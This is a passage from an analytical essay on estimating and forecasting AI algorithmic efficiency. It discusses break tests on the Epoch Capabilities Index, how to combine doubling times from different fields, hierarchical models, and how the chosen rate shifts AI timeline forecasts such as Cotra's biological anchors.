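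Three dates are obvious candidates for a break. The Transformer appeared in 2017, and splitting the older perplexity data at that year gave the only pronounced change of pace. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which used about 160 times as much training compute as the largest GPT-2. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, the first reasoning model available to the public.

### Three ways to test for a break

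The simplest check is to fit one straight line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the suspected date, and compare the slopes. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. For a date chosen in advance, the Chow test compares the improvement in fit with what chance would produce:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [RSS₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the single line, RSS₂ is the same sum for the two lines, and n is the number of data points. The 2 is the number of extra parameters (one slope and one intercept), and the 4 is the total number of slopes and intercepts for the two lines.

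The Epoch Capabilities Index supplies data for a small example. It combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. These are the best scores at the end of each half-year, from Epoch AI's table:

| Half-year ending | Best score |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | 118.6 |
| December 2022 | 118.6 |
| June 2023 | 125.8 |
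| December 2023 | 125.8 |
| June 2024 | 132.3 |
| December 2024 | 142.3 |
| June 2025 | 148.8 |
| December 2025 | 154.0 |

A single line through these points rises 10.8 points a year and leaves an RSS₁ of 64.2. Suppose a forecaster chose September 2024 in advance because of o1-preview. The line through the first five points rises 6.9 points a year, the line through the last three rises 11.7, and RSS₂ is 14.0:

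F = (50.2 ÷ 2) ÷ (14.0 ÷ 4) ≈ 7.2

With no break, F would exceed 6.9 only 5% of the time, so the test narrowly finds one.

A forecaster with no date in mind can try every split and keep the one with the highest F value. Three splits leave at least three points on each side, and their F values are 6.7, 5.8 and 7.2. But trying three splits makes a large value more likely to occur by chance. A standard correction for this raises the threshold to 13.5, far above the highest value of 7.2.

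The result is fragile in other ways. Without the June 2022 score, F for September 2024 drops to 3.5, and the threshold rises to 9.6 because fewer points remain. The test also assumes that the points are independent, but two scores appear twice because no better model came out in those half-years.

Changing the measure can create a false break. If progress was steady but a forecaster joins a perplexity series to an index series with a conversion that is 50% too high, the slope changes at the join, and all three methods will tend to find a break there. Better statistics can't fix this without models that researchers have scored on both measures.

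Checking predictions against later data is often more informative than testing the old data again. In the example, the single line reaches about 160 when extended to September 2026, and the line through the last three points reaches about 163. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 that month. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new benchmarks arrive, but the score fits the faster trend better.

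### The acceleration in the capabilities index

In the full analysis, Epoch AI used the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, each time fitting two lines that had to meet at the break, and the best fit put the break on 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an increase of 85 to 90% in the rate.

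The broken line did better on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line did better in 90% of the resamples on one score and in about 80% on the other. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those fall within about the first three months. GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range of 18 points, which is more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The index therefore gives much better evidence about the pace since 2024 than about the pace before. It starts in December 2021, so it can't show whether there was a break in 2017 or 2020.

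The interval for the date is also odd because it ends before o1-preview came out. This may be because the two lines have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, two joined lines can only approximate it by starting to climb earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this restriction. For each of four capability measures, it fits eight curves to early data and compares how well they predict later data. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data are consistent with either a sharp break or a gradual speed-up.

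A single straight line best predicted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, but that WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

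Task length shows a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to figures Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and has doubled every 131 days since 2023. This support is weaker than it looks because both trends are based on many of the same models and the same kinds of task.

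False positives are common when searching for a break. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested their break detector on artificial data with no acceleration, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up beginning in April 2024, just below the 2-fold threshold they had set. This result alone would leave considerable doubt, but the successful predictions of later data make a real speed-up likely, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

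### From capability to efficiency

Faster progress in capability could come from more compute as well as from better algorithms. To separate them, Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the effect of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. It was estimated within generations because models of different sizes in the same generation share the same algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

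This is a doubling time of 4.6 months, but the range across the three generations is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. The same data give 2.7-fold a year when k is estimated from all models at once. That method probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold a year.

The equation can also convert a break in capability growth into a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, it contributed 0.168 × ln(4.5) ≈ 0.253 capability units a year. Total capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. Subtracting the contribution of compute leaves 0.099 units a year for algorithms before that date and 0.436 after, equivalent to algorithmic gains of 1.8-fold and 13-fold a year. A doubling in the rate of capability growth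 can therefore imply a much larger increase in the algorithmic rate. However, the 13-fold figure is too high if developers used reinforcement learning or longer answers to add compute that the 4.5-fold rate doesn't count.

However, Ho and colleagues also grouped models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least training compute needed to reach each band. That minimum fell 2-fold to 400-fold per year, depending on the band. The two highest bands, around the level of the reasoning model o1, were among the slowest at 2-fold. They contain eight and six models, so this is only weak evidence that faster gains in capability need not bring faster savings in training compute.

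### Catching up and pushing ahead

Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, while frontier efficiency is how much more a leading developer gets from its compute with no better model to learn from.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make catching up much faster. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Most estimates count only the small model's compute, so the reduction in compute looks like better algorithms even though it depended on the large model. Distillation doesn't give a developer at the frontier the same advantage.

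The 60-fold figure in the title of MIRI's article is a catch-up rate. Ho's survey for Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold a year from Aaron Scher of MIRI, along with an overall guess of 20-fold and an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A forecaster could reasonably use these rates to predict when smaller developers will match today's best models, but they are a poor choice for forecasting the best models themselves. Distillation may not explain the whole difference, since adding distilled models to the *Rosetta Stone* data left the estimate at about 5-fold.

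### The case that little has changed

Several newer estimates are close to 3-fold a year, near the 2.7-fold implied by the older 8.4-month trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given GPQA score fell about 5-fold a year.

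To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition among sellers keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA, costs fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The corresponding figure for competition mathematics was 3.3-fold. But the results depend heavily on the choice of models. Including downloadable models that were not good value reduced the GPQA figure to 0.85-fold, which means no progress.

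| Estimate | Compute measured | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same data, k from all models | Training | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Same data, ordinary regression | Training | 20× | 7–40× |
| Scher's overall guess | Training, catch-up | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10× | 2–50× |
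| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA | Inference | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

The similarity between the 3.2-fold and 2.7-fold figures is poor evidence against a break, because the older rate is for training and the newer one is for inference. The price data also begin in April 2024, the month of the suspected break, so they include no earlier period for comparison. Tadepalli's average of 0.92 log points (2.5-fold) a year does not show whether a break occurred either, because it combines the GPQA result with older training estimates, which assumes that the two periods belong together.

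A better argument is that reinforcement learning and long answers use additional compute. If a developer doubles its compute by adding a stage of training, the resulting improvement shouldn't count as algorithmic progress. But this can explain only a limited amount. Raising reinforcement learning from 10% to 100% of pre-training compute increases total training compute from 1.1 to 2 times pre-training compute, a one-time rise of 1.8-fold. A forecaster should subtract the effect of this rise from the recent rate and not extrapolate it.

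DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a rough check, because R1 is V3 with reinforcement learning added. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took 18% more training compute, and its time horizon was 27 minutes compared with V3's 18. By the *Rosetta Stone* conversion, that difference in horizon is equivalent to using about 1.8 times as much training compute. The extra compute therefore explains only part of the gain, and better methods or longer answers explain the rest. But the difference could also be noise, because the uncertainty ranges for the two horizons overlap so much.

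Spending on inference has grown faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. With cost held constant, progress on GPQA among good-value models was about half as fast. Record holders improved only 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend in mathematics and 12% faster in programming. The acceleration is clearest in these two areas, so higher inference spending probably doesn't explain most of it.

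### What the headline rates mix together

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three popular estimates: the 8-month halving time for training compute, a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the 3-fold inference result. All three imply doubling times of six to eight months. The essay argues that they describe unrelated things and agree by coincidence.

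On this account, the 8-month rate mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scale, and the inference gains come mainly from distilling ever better large models into small ones. Amodei's figure may count some hardware growth twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Engineers then bring that share back to 60%. It would be a mistake to record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain if compute growth already counts the extra chips in full.

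The essay estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Its author acknowledges having no experience training language models, so the breakdown is an informed outsider's guess. The double-counting argument doesn't depend on those numbers and applies to any forecast that multiplies a developer's own efficiency figure by growth in compute.

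Comparing GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, gives a rate that covers all the changes since 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to learning algorithms and 2.5 to engineering. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold, which means efficiency doubled every 12.6 months. That is close to Forethought's figure of 13 months for progress at fixed compute, and much slower than the rates people quote for the frontier.

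### When to pool old and new data

A forecaster can combine data from older language models with newer data under three conditions. Both sets must measure the same kind of compute, their measures must have a known conversion between them, and a forecast from the older data alone must have predicted the newer results within its stated interval. A wide interval makes the third condition easier to meet, so that condition needs care.

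Pooling is reasonable for pre-training. The 95% interval around the 8.4-month halving time corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of 6-fold a year is just inside that range, and both estimates are of training compute saved.

Ho's 10-fold guess, which includes reinforcement learning, lies outside that interval. Older data should therefore inform only the pre-training part of a forecast of reasoning models' total efficiency. The perplexity record contains no measurements of inference efficiency, so forecasts of running costs should use data from 2024 onward. The same starting date suits forecasts of capability in mathematics and programming. For work that computers can't easily check, nobody has shown a break, but the records are too short to rule one out. A forecaster should therefore calculate the result for such work both with and without the older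 data.

These choices need regular review. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but cautioned that the public has to rely heavily on its judgement. If AI systems are already speeding up research that much, even data from 2024 and 2025 may belong to an earlier period.

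## Combining histories that disagree

Doubling times for algorithms range from four months to more than six years:

| Field | Period | Doubling time (months) | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 76 | 1.7× |
| SAT solving | 1999–2019 | 46–55 | 2.1–2.5× |
| Mixed integer programming | 2001–2020 | 42 | 2.7× |
| Median algorithm family, inputs of size one billion | Several decades | 34 | 3.4× |
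| Chess | 2013–2024 | 19 | 9× |
| Image classification, matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 16 | 13× |
| Reinforcement learning, samples only | 2015–2019 | 11 | 44× |
| Language models, rebuilt change by change | 2012–2023 | 11 | 44× |
| Image classification, fitted curve | 2012–2022 | 9 | 100× |
| Language models, fitted curve | 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 140× |
| Machine translation | 2014–2017 | 4–6 | 1,000–33,000× |

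Speech recognition has no entry because nobody has converted its error rates into compute. A forecaster who used linear programming as the reference class would expect efficiency to less than double in five years, while one who used translation would expect at least a thousandfold gain.

### Using only the closest match

The simplest response is to use the field most like frontier AI and ignore the rest. For the rate of progress, that means older language models, with a doubling time of 8.4 months. This follows Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and it keeps out irrelevant evidence. If solvers improve slowly for reasons that don't apply to trained models, including their record lowers the forecast rate of progress without making the forecast more accurate.

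The drawback is that the forecast inherits every flaw of one study, and a flaw could be serious. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill simulated data using the real dates and dataset sizes of the language models behind the 8.4-month figure, with the true improvement set at 45% a year. A standard regression estimated 16.5% a year when developers with better algorithms tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill warns against taking the exact size of these errors too seriously, since it depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

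Newer measurements provide a partial check. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the growth in METR's time horizons, divides it by the effect of extra compute when algorithms stay the same, and subtracts the growth in compute. The remainder, which includes gains from post-training, is about 3.5-fold a year, a doubling every 6.6 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate 6-fold a year among the most capable models. Their estimate is 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold, when they follow the models with the best algorithms for their date.

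Both studies estimate the effect of compute within families of models that share the same algorithms, which avoids the bias Whitfill describes. His first-pass correction suggested that the 8.4-month figure overstates progress ninefold, and these studies make that less likely. But someone who uses only the closest match still has to choose between several direct estimates.

### Averaging on the right scale

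A forecaster can instead average across several fields, giving more weight to those that resemble frontier AI. The six similarity tests help rank the fields, but they don't give exact weights.

The harder problem is what to average. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to mixed integer programming, chess, vision and language, with doubling times of 42, 19, 9 and 8 months (the last rounded down from 8.4). There are three natural ways to average them:

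- mean of the doubling times: (42 + 19 + 9 + 8) ÷ 4 = 19.5 months
- geometric mean: (42 × 19 × 9 × 8)^¼ ≈ 15.5 months
- mean of the growth rates: 4 ÷ (1/42 + 1/19 + 1/9 + 1/8) ≈ 12.8 months

All three are averages of the same four numbers, yet over five years they give gains of about 8-fold, 15-fold and 26-fold.

If each rate is equally likely to hold, the mean of the doubling times is the expected wait for efficiency to double, which is 19.5 months. More than half of that comes from mixed integer programming, where progress is slow and the doubling time is very long.

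The mean growth rate suits questions about a fixed period. In five years, the four fields would produce 1.4, 3.2, 6.7 and 7.5 doublings. The average is 4.7, or one doubling every 12.8 months. Timeline models usually need this average because they add doublings from algorithms to doublings from physical compute.

The geometric mean is better for describing a typical field. It gives the same answer whether the forecaster starts from doubling times or growth rates, and it treats a field twice as fast as the average as just as unusual as one half as fast. It's therefore the natural choice for the statistical model described below.

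Averaging the gains themselves is riskier, because the fastest field dominates the average more as the forecast gets longer. The four five-year gains average 74-fold, equivalent to doubling every 9.7 months. The ten-year gains average about 11,000-fold, equivalent to doubling every 9 months, and language alone accounts for three quarters of their total.

Whether the forecaster averages growth rates or doubling times can matter more than the weights. Suppose the forecaster gives language a weight of 50%, vision 25%, chess 15% and mixed integer programming 10%. Averaging the growth rates then gives a doubling time of 10 months. Changing the weights to 30% for language, 20% for vision, 30% for chess and 20% for mixed integer programming raises it to 12.5 months. Keeping the original weights but averaging the doubling times gives 13.3 months.

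### Keeping the disagreement visible

Averaging also hides how far apart the four fields are. With equal weights, the mean of the growth rates implies a 26-fold gain over five years, but the rates for mixed integer programming and chess imply gains of less than 10-fold, and those for vision and language imply more than 100-fold.

A mixture gives each of these outcomes its own probability. With the 50/25/15/10 weights, a forecaster would assign a 25% chance to a gain below 10-fold and a 75% chance to a gain above 100-fold. This is more useful than one central number for someone who has to prepare for the fast case.

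Each field should contribute a range, not just a single rate. The 95% interval for vision runs from under 4 months to over 25, so even a forecaster certain that vision was the right analogue would need a wide forecast.

Ho and colleagues did something similar within one field in their 2024 study of language models, combining the estimates from the ten best of around 90 versions of their equation. The resulting interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months, is wider than the one from their main equation and better reflects how much the result depends on the choice of equation.

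A mixture assumes that frontier AI will behave like one of the listed fields, but there is no obvious reason it should. Frontier AI could improve at a rate no older field has shown.

### Treating fields as draws from a population

A hierarchical model allows for differences between histories. It treats the known fields as a sample from a wider population of software fields, each with its own rate of algorithmic progress, and frontier AI as another member of that population. The known fields supply a prior, a range of plausible rates for frontier AI before the forecaster considers direct evidence. The forecaster then updates the prior with measurements of language models.

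A simplified version starts with the three fields other than language, whose doubling times are 42, 19 and 9 months. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.74, 2.94 and 2.20. Their mean is 2.96, which corresponds to a median doubling time of about 19 months, and their standard deviation is 0.77. If the logarithms of doubling times follow a bell curve, about two thirds of fields should have doubling times between 9 and 42 months.

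Now add the direct measurement of 8.4 months, which has a logarithm of 2.13. The interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.295 on the same scale. Each source gets a weight equal to one over its squared standard deviation:

weight of the prior = 1 ÷ 0.77² ≈ 1.69

weight of the measurement = 1 ÷ 0.295² ≈ 11.5

updated logarithm = (1.69 × 2.96 + 11.5 × 2.13) ÷ 13.2 ≈ 2.23

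The updated doubling time is e^2.23, or about 9.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 16 months. The older fields get 13% of the weight and move the estimate by less than a month.

This result is not very sensitive to the prior. Three fields are too few to show precisely how much the whole population varies, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.8. At 0.4, the updated doubling time would be 11 months, and at 4.8 it would stay at 8.4 months. The choice of solver study also matters little. If the 13 months from Hernandez and Brown replaced the 42 months for mixed integer programming, the prior would have a median of 13 months and a standard deviation of 0.37, and the updated estimate would be 10 months.

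The result depends much more on how far the forecaster trusts the direct measurement. With the wider interval from the ten equations, the updated doubling time is about 11 months, and the older fields get 40% of the weight. The ordinary interval also excludes systematic error of the kind Whitfill describes. If the forecaster's 95% range allowed the measurement to be off by up to a factor of nine in either direction, the updated doubling time would be 15 months, and the older fields would get about 70% of the weight.

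A factor of nine is probably too pessimistic, because the newer studies avoid the suspected bias and still find fast progress. The older fields should therefore have a minor role in estimating today's rate, mainly as insurance against a mistake in the language-model studies.

The model also assumes that, before seeing the data, the forecaster had no reason to expect frontier AI to progress faster or slower than the other fields. That is doubtful, because only vision among the three depended on trained networks throughout its record. Estimating separate averages for trained and hand-written systems would fix this in principle, but the trained group would contain only vision, and one field is too few to show how much such fields vary.

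### Today's rate and how long it lasts

Older fields are more useful than language models for judging how long rapid progress can last, because rapid progress in language models hasn't clearly ended. Progress in linear programming was once about as fast as in language models, then slowed several-fold within a decade.

A forecaster can allow for such a slowdown by starting with the direct estimate and gradually moving the rate back towards that of the wider population. Suppose efficiency doubles every 9.3 months for two years and every 19 months for the next three. It then improves 22-fold over five years, compared with 88-fold if the initial rate continues throughout. The switch after two years is invented, but extending the initial rate for five years also assumes that it won't end sooner.

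Progress can also speed up, as it did in chess and translation after neural networks arrived, so as the forecast drifts towards the population average, its range should widen in both directions.

### A ten-year backtest

About ten years ago, a forecaster relying on older fields could have used the rule, drawn from Grace's 2013 survey, that algorithms contribute 50 to 100% as much as hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade. The rule then predicts 2.5 to 5 doublings from algorithms, a gain of about 6-fold to 32-fold.

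The smooth trend in Ho and colleagues' study gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, almost 700 times the top of the predicted range. The fastest example from the early surveys, the N-body problem with its 11-month doubling time, would have predicted a gain of only about 1,900-fold.

The size of the actual gain is in dispute, though:

| Estimate of the gain in language models | Gain | Compared with the rule's 6–32× |
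|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend | 22,000× | Far above |
| Rebuilt change by change, at 2023 levels of compute | 3,360× | Far above |
| Rebuilt change by change, at 10¹⁶ operations | 20× | Within the range |
| Smooth trend with Whitfill's ninefold correction | 3× | Below |

The estimates cover periods of nine to eleven years, but these differences in length are trivial compared with the gaps between the estimates. The two reconstructions come from Gundlach and colleagues, and both of the large figures are extrapolations. Even so, the rule almost certainly predicted too little progress for frontier models, though it may have been about right for models trained on a modest budget.

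The assumption about hardware caused much of the error at the frontier. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over these years, or 20 doublings, because developers bought faster chips and far more of them. Given that growth, the rule predicts 10 to 20 doublings from algorithms, or 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold. Both large estimates fall inside that range. However, a forecaster in 2013 would have had to foresee the spending, and an estimate can easily fall inside a range that spans three orders of magnitude.

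A hierarchical model would have done better than the rule with two-year hardware doublings. Grace's survey gives doubling times of roughly 39 months for SAT, 24 for chess and 12 for mixed integer programming. A prior based on these figures has a median of 22 months and a standard deviation of 0.59 on the logarithmic scale. The forecaster would have considered a doubling time of 8.4 months or less unlikely but possible, with a probability of about 5%, or about 14% after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only three fields.

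This is a single test, and I know of no way to repeat it on independent cases.

 Even so, it counts against condensing a survey of very different fields into one narrow rule.

### How Eth and Davidson weighted the evidence

Eth and Davidson faced the same problem in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted a current rate of software progress, as a starting point for asking what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. They compared five kinds of evidence:

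| Evidence | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 15 months (running), 16 months (training) |
| Translation | 4 and 6 months |
| Game playing | 25 days (Dota), 4 months (Go) |
| Language models | About 8 months (training), 3.6 months (cost of running) |
| Algorithms in general | Almost none for nearly half, 1–3 years for about a quarter, under a year for about a quarter |

Eth and Davidson gave language models the most weight because they are more likely than the other systems to become the automated researchers in question, and because the study of language model training used far more data than the other AI studies. They used algorithms in general as an outside check on how surprising the AI results were. They also thought this category might indicate how fast software would improve if AI moved to a very different approach, which is a sensible use for a category that is a poor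 match for AI today.

They then adjusted the language-model figures. They considered 8 months too slow, because it leaves out post-training improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompts. They considered the running-cost figure, which they rounded to 4 months, too fast, because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduce prices. They used the midpoint, 6 months, for both training and running.

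The weighting is reasonable, but one of the arguments for it is weak. Eth and Davidson note that language models also have the median rate of the five categories. That depends on using Go and Dota for game playing, and each of those estimates compares only two systems. Language models would no longer be the median if game playing were represented by the 10 to 18 months measured for sample efficiency on Atari games, which Eth and Davidson mention but set aside as a different kind of efficiency.

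The 6-month figure has held up fairly well. It lies between the 6.6 months implied by METR's time horizons and the 4.6 months from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It may be slightly fast for running costs, since *The Price of Progress* found about 7 months on GPQA after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The adjustment makes a large difference over time. Doubling every 6 months gives about a 1,000-fold gain in five years, compared with 140-fold at 8.4 months.

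### Counting the same evidence twice

Every method of combining estimates goes wrong if the forecaster treats related figures as independent. The simplest case is when one source repeats another's estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2- to 6-fold a year and cites a 2024 study. That range matches the interval around the 8.4-month estimate, so it adds no new measurement.

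Partial overlap is harder to spot. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* notes that its 3.5-fold rate closely matches the 2024 study. The agreement is some evidence for the rate, because the two studies use different measures of performance. But the paper has more in common with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Both newer studies relied on Meta's Llama 3.1 to estimate the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that family, which implied a 20-fold yearly gain, while the two older Llama families implied 4- and 5-fold. Their capability scores also explain 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), so the two newer studies largely track the same improvement.

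A simple formula shows the cost of overlap. If n estimates are equally precise and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four estimates with a correlation of 0.5 carry only as much information as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlations here, but they are clearly not zero.

Progress in different fields can also share causes. Neural networks transformed several fields within a few years, and the Transformer contributed to both the translation estimates and much of the gain in language modeling. Rapid progress in these fields is therefore closer to one case than to several independent ones. The solver histories overlap too, because mixed integer programs contain linear programs.

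Grouping related fields before averaging makes the forecast depend less on how many similar fields are on the list. Adding linear programming (76 months) and SAT (about 50) to the four fields used earlier raises the doubling time implied by their average growth rate from 12.8 months to 17.3. Predicted progress slows only because the list now has three kinds of solver. If the forecaster averages the solvers first and counts them as one field, the result is 13.0 months.

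Forecasters can also double count evidence they already know. *Estimating Idea Production* warns against building a prior from beliefs that already reflect the data, because the data then influence the result twice. It recommends starting from a deliberately vague prior and adding any other evidence explicitly. In the worked update above, including language in the prior would have changed the answer only from 9.3 months to 9.1. The danger is greater when a forecaster reads that language models improve quickly, dismisses solvers as irrelevant for that reason, and then presents the language-model rate as independent confirmation.

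## How the choice changes timeline forecasts

A forecaster can put the chosen doubling time into a timeline model. The growth rate of physical compute affects how much the resulting date depends on the choice of historical field.

### The calculation

Many timeline models estimate how much effective compute developers would need to train an AI with some level of ability, then work out when they will have it. Cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms all increase effective compute. Their effects multiply, so their doublings add:

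years to wait = log₂(effective compute required ÷ effective compute available) ÷ (doublings per year from hardware + spending + algorithms)

The borrowed rate is the last term. Suppose the target needs 1,000 times the effective compute available today, which is 9.97 doublings. If physical compute grows 5-fold a year, hardware and spending together supply 2.32 doublings a year. An algorithmic doubling time of 24 months adds 0.5, and one of 8 months adds 1.5:

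- 24 months: 9.97 ÷ 2.82 ≈ 3.5 years
- 8 months: 9.97 ÷ 3.82 ≈ 2.6 years

The second rate is three times as fast as the first, but the forecast dates are less than a year apart. If physical compute stops growing, only algorithmic progress can close the gap, and the dates are 13 years apart.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | 24-month doubling | 16-month doubling | 8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
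| 5-fold | 3.5 years | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 5.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.4-fold (Moore's law) | 10.0 years | 8.0 years | 5.0 years |
| None | 20 years | 13 years | 6.6 years |

A million-fold gap would double every number in the table, and with them the differences between columns.

A forecast for frontier models also needs a rate that applies to them. At MIRI's catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gap would close in 1.7 years with no extra compute, but that rate doesn't apply to the leading models.

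The slow-growth rows could soon become relevant, because Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that compute growth will start slowing in about four years. A mediocre analogue is therefore adequate for a forecast two years out, but a forecast for the late 2030s needs a better one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra made her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, probably held most of the money in AI safety.

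Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI, she used six comparisons with biology to estimate the training compute required with 2020 algorithms. The central estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ operations, based on the brain's activity from birth to age 32, to 10⁴¹, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then lowered the requirement for each later year to account for better algorithms, which is arithmetically the same as raising effective compute.

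She slowed the 16-month halving time for image classification to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the comparison, and limited the total saving:

| Basis for the compute requirement | Halving time | Maximum saving | Time to reach the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 3.5 years | 100× | 23 years |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 3 years | 100× | 20 years |
| Brain-like speed, genome-sized model | 3 years | 1,000× | 30 years |
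| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 2 years | 1,000× | 20 years |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 2 years | 10,000× | 27 years |
| All of evolution | 2 years | 100,000× | 33 years |

The last column assumes steady halving until the limit. Cotra, quoted by Hadshar, varies the figures because there should be less room to reduce the requirement further if it is already low.

The limits on total savings weaken the effect of the borrowed rate on later dates. For medium tasks, an 8.4-month halving time would use up the 1,000-fold saving by 2027 instead of 2040, and after 2040 the two rates would give the same requirement. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's rate with a faster one therefore also has to reconsider the limit, which can't be inferred from a halving time.

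Before the limit, her model was quite sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress because she expected physical compute to grow slowly. She projected that from 2025 the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and spending would double every two, which together give only 0.9 doublings of physical compute a year. Closing a 1,000-fold gap then takes 7.1 years with a two-year algorithmic halving time and 4.2 years with an 8-month one.

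The model gave a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and only about 8% before 2030.

### Changing the inputs

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 without citing a faster rate of progress from another historical field. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that this would be easier than automating science in general. She took more seriously the possibility that scaled-up language models would suffice. She also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been almost ten times too low. At her own growth rates, that correction alone moves the forecast two to three years earlier.

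In a tournament the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records, how much ImageNet training efficiency would improve by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar and the institute converted the answers into a halving time, then used it and the tournament's forecasts of compute prices and spending as alternative inputs to Cotra's model.

The model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' median inputs, and about 46% by 2050 with Cotra's. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters' own median estimate for 2070 was 3.75%, so they evidently didn't accept the rest of the model.

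Hadshar also tried slowing the ImageNet rate, as Cotra had, and the results barely changed. Cotra's limits on algorithmic savings may be part of the reason, since a slower rate still reaches the same limit eventually. The assumptions about prices and spending mattered more.

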